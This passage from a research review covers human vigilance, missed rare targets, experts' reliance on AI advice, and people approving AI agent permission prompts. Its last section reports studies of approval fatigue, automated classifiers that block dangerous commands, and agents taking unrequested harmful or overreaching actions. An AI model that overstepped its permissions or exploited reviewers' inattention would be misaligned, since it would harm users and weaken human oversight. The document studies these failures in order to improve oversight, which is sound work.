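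In 2013, Hancock argued almost the opposite. He said that experimenters create the decrement by imposing an artificial watch on people, and that it may rarely occur outside the laboratory. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should resemble real work more closely, but reply that similar declines occur among people supervising automated cars or doing surveillance and military monitoring.

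A hard limit on continuous attention would explain why breaks help, but it less easily explains why feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments, since feedback gives the watcher no rest. If the decline were mostly a matter of effort, though, urging people to concentrate should have worked. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a modest effect and that the evidence for a hard limit is not decisive. Their case against relying on willpower is stronger than their case for any particular limit in minutes.

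### Misses when targets are rare

Experiments on the low-prevalence effect use a different kind of task. Mackworth's signals were brief, so anyone who looked away during one missed it. Wolfe points out that a radiologist or baggage screener works with an image that stays on the screen until they choose to move on.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested whether rarity still mattered under those conditions. People without professional experience searched for tools among overlapping objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also raised fewer false alarms when tools were rare. In the rare condition, each person had to search around 2,000 images to get about 20 chances to find a tool, which is why researchers seldom run such experiments with busy experts.

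Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, attribute the effect to two decisions. Searchers decide whether each object they look at resembles the target closely enough, and they decide when to give up and call the image clear. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence from each object and give up sooner, while their sensitivity stays about the same. Eye-tracking studies have found that searchers often never look at the rare target, and that when they do, they are more likely to dismiss it.

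*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) lists seven attempted remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of searches in which targets were common, with feedback, improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing slower responses should have helped if giving up early were the main problem. More time with an image may not make people more willing to believe that it contains a target.

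Some misses in these experiments happen because people press the wrong key. Someone who has pressed "absent" a hundred times in a row may press it again just as they notice the target, and will often catch the mistake if they can correct their last response. But in a 2009 experiment by Van Wert and colleagues, people could make such corrections and still often missed some types of rare target.

The chance of spotting a target may depend on how often that kind of target appears, rather than on how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been unfamiliar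 or hard to recognise. Even so, if 2% of the work a team reviews contains errors, a particular dangerous error may be far rarer, and the team's overall hit rate may be a poor guide to its chance of catching that error.

### How much mind-wandering explains

Research on rare targets has also considered the idea that boredom causes lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 60 people searching online for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for the others. After one in four of the 1,420 searches, the computer asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the task or about something else.

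People missed more targets when their minds were wandering. On displays that contained a T, people in the rare-target group also reported more mind-wandering. Target frequency often added little to predictions of errors that already took mind-wandering into account. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind-wandering accounts for much, but not all, of the low-prevalence effect.

The experiment gives reasons to accept only the second half of that conclusion. Each person searched under only one level of rarity, but their attention varied from moment to moment, so the data contained far more information about mind-wandering than about rarity. Even so, one of the statistical analyses found a direct effect of rarity on misses. Mind-wandering alone also does not easily explain the response times. People in the rare-target group were quicker to call empty displays clear, but mind-wandering slowed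 those responses, so something else must have led them to give up early.

### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether rarity affects experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into the ordinary flow of work at an American hospital's breast-screening service. Fourteen radiologists, with 5 to 30 years of experience, had agreed to take part.

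Screening had originally found some of the cancers. Others came from mammograms taken one or two years before a diagnosis, which radiologists had read as normal at the time although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The normal cases came from women with no evidence of cancer for at least two more years. Each test case had an invented name and record, and one radiologist read it as if it belonged to a real patient. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported spotting one earlier. Adding the test cases raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, so cancer was still rare.

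Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. In this session, half the cases showed cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

| | Ordinary clinical work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The laboratory figures exclude cases that the same radiologist had already read in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The missed cancers were therefore visible, though some were hard to detect.

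Both the criterion and d′ seem to have changed between the clinic and the laboratory. Calculated from the overall rates, c was about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the laboratory, so the readers were more willing to flag a case when cancer was common. But d′ was also higher in the laboratory, at about 1.8 compared with 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, a fall in misses to 12% would have raised false alarms to about 42%, rather than 27%. These estimates are rough because they come from 50 cases of each kind and pool readings from several people.

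A higher d′ could mean that something besides rarity helped the laboratory readers, who had no clinic to run and no real patients depending on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses in the clinic, because radiologists should have been more motivated when reading for real patients. Their argument is reasonable but does not rule out interruptions or time pressure. Tiredness during the session cannot explain the result, since a three-hour sitting should, if anything, have increased misses in the laboratory.

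The researchers could not have isolated the effect of rarity. Putting cancer into half of the clinic's cases would have revealed the experiment, and reading thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would have taken too long. Wolfe suggests that perhaps half of the cancers missed in screening are missed because cancer is rare. Data on 50 cancers from one hospital are not enough to establish that share, but they make a considerable effect plausible. Wolfe also reports similar effects among cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer, and newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), a paper on inserting known targets as a remedy, adds drivers watching for road hazards.

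### How feedback changes the criterion

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, tested how general the pattern is. Each comparison was between searches where 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and searches where 40% to 60% did. Most of the low rates were between 2% and 5%.

They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in standard deviations. The criterion was stricter when targets were rare, by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), which is a very large effect by the standards of psychology. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, and the interval from −0.11 to 0.37 included zero. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The criterion shift grew as the gap between the two target rates widened.

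Telling people after every search whether they were right increased the shift by about 0.97, though that estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.08 to 1.86. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may teach people to expect nothing. Summaries at the end of a block of searches made no clear difference, but all six results on them came from a single publication.

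Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people widened a category as clear examples of it became scarce. When threatening faces became rarer, for instance, participants began to classify more of the ambiguous faces as threatening. In search tasks, withholding feedback usually weakens or removes the stricter criterion without reversing it.

The average of 1.80 may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish striking results more readily than weak ones. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier reason. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because these lacked the necessary data. Neither problem is likely to account for all of an effect this large, but both make its exact size uncertain.

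Caruso and colleagues expect experiments with constant feedback to overstate the effect in many workplaces, because most reviewers get little feedback. But the radiologists in the hospital study also got no immediate feedback on most cases, and they missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory.

### From signals and X-rays to documents and code

The classic vigilance experiments apply most directly to someone watching events that pass whether or not the person is ready, such as an AI agent's actions scrolling up a screen. They apply less well to a review queue, because a document stays in place during a lapse and a reviewer who notices that their mind has wandered can reread. In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the experiments of his day that detection does not decline over a watch when signals stay in place.

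Review work also differs from these experiments in pace. A member of the example team makes one decision every 3 minutes, while the slowest task in See and colleagues' analysis would present 15 events in that time. A code reviewer may read a new line every few seconds, but it is hard to say whether a line of code is an "event" in the way a jump of the clock hand is. A manager therefore cannot use a curve from a two-hour clock test to predict how many documents someone can read before their accuracy falls. Better evidence comes from workplace records and from a trial that reversed the order in which mammogram readers saw their cases.

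The findings on rarity probably carry over better, because the experiments used material that stays on the screen and some tested experts at work. Like someone searching an X-ray, a person reading a contract or a code change has to decide whether an oddity is suspicious enough to flag, and when to stop looking and approve. A team whose AI is wrong 2% of the time is also within the range that Caruso and colleagues studied, though an error rate of 0.2% would be below nearly all of their data.

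None of these experiments asked people to find mistakes in long documents or programs. The closest are a word task and a task of judging proposals for scientific studies. In the word task, by Thomson and colleagues, the criterion became stricter even though people were judging meaning. In the proposal task, by Levari and colleagues, people began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals as unethical ones became scarcer. A reviewer who sees few serious errors might therefore start flagging trivial ones instead of approving too much.

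Text and code can also contain kinds of errors that have no equivalent in an X-ray search, such as a missing safety check or a figure on page 2 that contradicts one on page 30. A reviewer can look at every line and still miss such an error because they don't understand what should be there. Laboratory findings on when people stop searching provide little evidence about how well they understand what they read.

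## Experiments on experts correcting an AI's judgment

In the experiments on long watches and rare targets, people saw only the evidence. Someone reviewing an AI's work usually sees the AI's answer too, and a common worry is that reviewers under pressure will simply adopt it. To test this, experimenters compare people's decisions with and without the AI's answer, both when they are under pressure and when they are not.

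### Measuring reliance on an AI

Frequent agreement with an AI doesn't show that a reviewer relies on it, because the reviewer may have reached the same verdicts unaided. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Even the rate of accepting incorrect advice can overstate the AI's influence on errors. In an experiment with difficult questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted the AI's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. But those who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time, so many of the people who adopted one would probably have been wrong without it.

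A stricter test counts wrong reversals, in which a person first answers correctly, then sees a wrong answer from the AI and switches to it. For numerical estimates, psychologists also use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the pathologist ignored the AI and 1 if they adopted its estimate. A high weight can be justified. If the person and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates is the best policy.

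### Pathologists with a ten-second timer

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes experts defer to AI. They recruited 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with help from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half the images. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

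| | No timer | Ten-second timer |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Wrong reversals | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the wrong reversals | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average weight given to the AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The experts crossed the 25% line towards the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. This corrected an error in 29 estimates and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of the total. Wrong reversals were no more frequent under the timer, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

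The number of wrong reversals, the most direct measure of deference in the experiment by Rosbach's group, was 19 both with and without time pressure. With so few, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points fewer wrong reversals under the timer to 4 points more. Other researchers sometimes claim more than these data allow. *Offloading Score* (2026), for example, includes the group's work in a list of "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on outside tools.

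The evidence for the increase in their size is no stronger. It comes from the same two sets of 19 estimates, which varied widely, and a rough 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from −4 to 21. Rosbach and colleagues report the increase descriptively and did not test it statistically.

The rise in the weight given to the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54, was statistically significant, but some of it could come from less consistent estimates made in haste. Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1 and ignores direction. If the pathologist in the example had moved away from the AI, from 20% to 10%, the score would still be 0.25, as though they had moved a quarter of the way towards it. This measure therefore counts any inconsistency between a person's two estimates as reliance, and people are probably less consistent with ten seconds to decide.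 A second analysis, which took direction into account, also found a greater weight on the AI under the timer. However, if hurried first estimates are noisier, that analysis will also tend to give them less weight and the AI more.

Relying more on the AI when hurried may also be sensible. The timer made the experts' own estimates worse, and the AI reduced their average error by 3.1 points with the timer and 1.8 points without it, although the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

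Nobody made a second set of estimates without the AI, so some of the 38 wrong reversals may have happened anyway. But the 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and no wrong reversal was possible. The rate must have been higher among the cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in pathology usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown. Their participants judged 20 images in each round and had no queue to clear.

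### Other tests of time pressure and mental load

Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one from 2008 in which people relied more on an automated aid when hurried, and one from 2022 in which they relied less on an aid. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with an AI's verdict as a second opinion. The experimenters added pressure by paying bonuses for correct answers, deducting pay for wrong ones or putting a time limit on the bonus. Pressure sometimes improved people's use of the advice and sometimes made it worse. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles and found that the effect of time pressure depended on the kind of help the AI gave and on how prone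 each person was to over-rely on it.

*Offloading Score* reports an experiment in which people had either one hour or four to complete a coding task with AI tools. Its purpose was to validate a new measure of reliance, on the assumption that people rely on AI more when hurried. A higher score in the one-hour group would support the measure only if that assumption is right, so it would not be independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

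Wrong advice can do considerable harm even without time pressure. Shaw and Nave let members of the public consult a chatbot while answering questions. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, people got about 46% right without the chatbot, 71% with it when its answer was correct, and about 31% with it when its answer was wrong. Wrong answers still reduced accuracy in a second experiment that added time pressure. A suggestion can also matter more than time pressure when no AI is involved. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, the framing of a case affected emergency physicians' chances of identifying a particular diagnosis, but time pressure had no measurable effect.

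A time limit is only an indirect way to simulate a heavy workload, and few experiments have varied mental load or the number of items directly. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did a second task while trying to tell real voices from fake ones, but they had no AI advice to accept or reject. In August 2026, Cao registered *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, a plan to give about 600 people easy and hard problems with correct or incorrect AI advice. The study is due to finish in February 2027 and will show how people use advice on harder problems, which may differ from how they use it at the end of a long queue.

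Studies of clinicians more often treat workload as a result of using AI than as a cause of relying on it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, covers trials of the first kind, including several of software that drafts doctors' notes. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, nevertheless treats as established that high mental load increases reliance. That may well be true, but the research still lacks an experiment that gives professionals the same AI errors in a short queue and a long one and compares how many they catch.

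### Teachers correcting an unfair mark

Experts can defer to an AI even when they have very little to do. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers each saw one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teacher could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others. The researchers told teachers, at random, that either a colleague or an AI had given the 5, and then asked what mark the work deserved.

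When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points from it if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label (95% confidence interval about 8% to 36%). When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

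The colleague's mark also strongly influenced teachers. The 5 was three points too low, and teachers who attributed it to a colleague left nearly half of that error uncorrected. The AI label added about 0.3 points to the remaining error. A reviewer who fails to correct an AI may therefore be influenced mostly by seeing an answer at all, whether it came from an AI or a person.

Teachers deferred to the AI even though the average teacher, surveyed at the end of the experiment, was slightly unwilling to let AI grade students and doubted that it was ethically acceptable. General scepticism about AI does not seem to be enough to make people correct its mistakes.

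Goulas and colleagues did not test fatigue or time pressure, but they suggest that either could make people rely more on an AI or more on their own judgment. Their experiment shows that people can defer to an AI even when they are not overloaded. An organisation that cut its reviewers' workload could still expect them to accept some wrong answers because they trust the source.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

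In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professionals made almost the opposite mistake. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates, and with and without the patient's clinical history. They treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer, and by that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

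When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18% on average. But their accuracy didn't improve overall, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's estimates made the radiologists more accurate when those estimates were close to zero, and less accurate when they were in the middle of the range.

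To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence. They worked with odds, the chance that disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log of final odds = b × (log of the factor by which the AI's estimate should change the odds) + d × (log of the odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would have a b and d of 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The radiologists' behaviour best fitted a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which means they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of its full weight.

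They also treated the AI's estimate as separate from their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A faint shadow may raise both the radiologist's suspicion and the AI's estimate, so a radiologist who treats the estimate as new evidence counts the shadow twice.

An invented case shows how the two mistakes can combine. A radiologist looking alone puts the chance of disease at 20%. If the AI's estimate were entirely new evidence, it would multiply the odds by 6 and raise the chance to 60%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, the radiologist ends at 32%. But if the AI is mostly picking up a shadow that the radiologist has already considered, its estimate might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.2. The correct figure would then be 23%, so the radiologist would have moved too far towards the AI's estimate despite heavily discounting it.

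This seems to have happened in the experiment. When the AI put the chance of disease between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw its estimate raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence perfectly would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The split would depend on the AI and the radiologists. Their AI was an image classifier from 2019 that could not use the clinical history. The radiologists had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient. AI assistance did not relieve their workload either, as they took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's estimates.

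### How people can rely on an AI both too little and too much

Other experiments with professionals have found heavy over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. The differences between accuracy with right and wrong suggestions exaggerate the harm from wrong ones, because they also include the benefit of right ones.

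Part of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers measure the two effects. Over-reliance concerns only the cases where the AI is wrong, while underweighting describes average behaviour over all cases. Suppose a pathologist always moves halfway towards the AI's estimate. If the pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, the final estimate is 50%. That is too little reliance on the AI if the truth is 60%, and over-reliance if the truth is 40%. Telling this pathologist to trust the AI less would only trade one kind of error for the other, as a change of criterion does.

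People may also examine a case less carefully because an AI has already given an answer. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an experiment in which people checked facts online. Participants responded too little to the AI's predictions, largely because they overrated their own judgment, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer who does this can give the AI too little weight and still miss its mistakes, because their own check was too brief to reveal them. A long queue might make it more tempting to save effort this way, but the experiment did not test workload.

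Expertise seems to help in some tasks and not others. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, people with more professional experience gave the AI less weight, and the most experienced readers in Dratsch's study made fewer errors after wrong suggestions. Among the Greek teachers, the effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with teaching experience. A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide because it may partly reflect the AI's influence. The pathology experts tended to give the AI more weight on images where they felt surer of their AI-assisted answer.

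### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether people would check an AI more critically if they knew how often it was wrong. In one experiment, 175 university students classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of cells.

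Students who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those ten samples. Students who had read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct misclassified 20%, and those who had read that 20% were wrong misclassified 13%. The two statements contain the same information, but only the one about errors improved results by a statistically reliable amount compared with no information, and only in the last five of the ten samples. The statement about errors did not noticeably reduce accuracy when the AI was right.

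Students who received no information later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. They had noticed its mistakes and often followed it anyway. Knowing an AI's average error rate is of limited help in deciding whether a particular answer is wrong.

In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute tested a general warning about AI errors and added a group that worked without AI. On the samples where the AI was wrong, people who used it made errors 32% of the time with the warning and 35% without it. People who worked alone made errors on only 4% of those samples. A warning takes almost no effort to add and may help a little, but here it prevented only a small share of the extra errors people made when using the AI.

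The students were not experts, and the task was easy enough that almost anyone could do it well without help. Vicente and Matute also did not test how long a warning stays effective. A reviewer who sees the same notice on every item for months may stop reading it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An organisation can instead hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. That at least requires the reviewer to examine the case independently, and it gives the organisation the data to count wrong reversals. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, and did much worse when they saw a wrong prediction from an AI. The paper also cites preliminary evidence from other studies that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI if they decide first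 and then see its prediction as a second opinion.

An AI can still influence people who make their own decision before seeing its feedback. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray images and then received feedback from an AI. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. With the overall averages, feedback would improve accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time, but the few errors it introduced might be serious.

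The chest X-ray experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists judge every case without the AI's estimates before judging it with them. They combined these results with those of 33 others, who had read each case both with and without AI in sessions at least two weeks apart. Across these two groups, they found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and counted shared evidence twice. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's protects a reviewer's first judgment, but the reviewer still has to learn how to combine the two.

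*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also tested splitting difficult questions into parts, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers. The results showed no comparable sign of over-reliance.

Answering first slows an overstretched team because each item needs a full review and then a second look. If the second look took 30 seconds, the example team could check about 514 items a day instead of 600, and its backlog would grow faster. Hurried reviewers might also enter a careless first answer just to see the AI's. But extra steps do not always feel burdensome. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's plan and found no significant difference in the mental load they reported.

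Answering before seeing the AI's answer suits decisions that a person could make alone, such as reading an X-ray or marking a test. But someone asked to approve an AI agent's next command may have no answer of their own to record.

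## Tests of people approving an AI agent's actions

A permission prompt is a message in which an AI agent describes its next step and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode shows these prompts before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. People who get hundreds of prompts a day tend to keep approving them without examining them, a habit known as approval fatigue.

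### A planted dangerous command

In a study from August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

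Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated classifier, which now handles such requests by default, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the check still let 11% of the commands through. Having a person review those commands would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers refused just 6 of the 116 that the check allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

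Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's refusal rate stayed flat. The fall resembles the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect problems as a monitoring task goes on. But someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has also learned to expect another harmless one, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

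The fall may also come partly from differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% describe different people. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the command appeared after a fixed time, for instance, testers who clicked quickly would have answered more prompts before reaching it, so the group that saw it after many prompts would have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic also does not give the size of that group. If it contained 100 testers, five refusals would be consistent with a true rate from 2% to 11%.

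### How well the comparison holds up

The testers had no project of their own to protect, and some may have reasonably assumed that little in a test environment could be harmed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and 82% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. In other ways, the test should have been easier than real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like a reasonable next step.

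The study also gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, as would a tester who refused every prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives a rate for an earlier version of the check. That version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, which is less than one a day for someone whose agent takes 200 actions a day. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because there were so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so people had already caught a few of these errors.

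Anthropic used the August study to justify a change to its own product, and it chose both the commands and the comparison. Even so, testers would have needed to refuse more than six times as many commands as they did to match the check. Low stakes and an unlucky design could explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

The result applies best to people who click through prompts all day. In its March post, Anthropic called the automated check "arguably a regression" for people who examine every action carefully. In August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice is sound only if reviewers give those few changes far more attention than the testers gave their prompts.

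Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under the automated check. But users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode would look safer than it was.

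### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They are evidently willing to refuse an agent when the decision seems worth their time. A plan covers much more of the work than a single command, and the user can compare it with what they wanted.

The 39% figure is good evidence that people engage with plans, but poor evidence that they judge them accurately. A user may reject a plan that contains no errors because they prefer another approach, and nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad.

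The 97% figure also excludes prompts that users have turned off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### How the habit forms

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners before running their survey, and several said they had stopped reading prompts. One had worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were all similar, and stopped caring. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read nothing and tested the result at the end.

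In the survey of 107 people about permission prompts, 34% said they had become less careful over time, 21% said they approved by default, and 48% said they read requests carefully. Respondents were probably less careful than they said, since people who approve out of habit may not notice that they do. For example, 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If people reliably did that, more of Anthropic's testers should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command.

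Some researchers have proposed permission systems that learn from a user's past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference. A system that treated every click as a considered choice could learn to repeat approvals the user gave carelessly when busy.

Uninformative prompts, as well as fatigue, can lead people to approve harmful actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that user review was a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. It typically showed the text of a command but not which files the command would change, so even an attentive person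 could not judge it. Some reports fell into both groups.

Public reports cannot show how often either problem occurs, because hardly anyone reports a prompt that worked. But the second problem would remain even if every reviewer were well rested.

### Rules set in advance

People could decide beforehand what an agent may do instead of answering every prompt. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading bank transactions and buying travel insurance.

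One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that overreached. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model refers some actions | Rules set in advance |
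|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreaching actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts about overreaching actions that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but people who wrote them stopped fewer overreaching actions. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) than that of the group that had to approve every action individually. It was 14.5 points lower than the second group's, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Total time, including time spent writing rules, was not reliably shorter.

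People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions until a prompt appeared, and then they usually approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private data, where "never" would not have blocked any action the task required, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

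It is unclear why the rule-writers approved so much. They saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so the people most opposed to an action may already have blocked it with "never". That would raise the approval rate among the remaining prompts, but it could not explain why more overreaching actions went ahead in total. People may have assumed that any action still reaching them after they had written rules was probably acceptable, but Yan did not test this.

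Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result does not depend on them. Among the randomly assigned participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules, the difference between writing rules and approving every action was 25 points.

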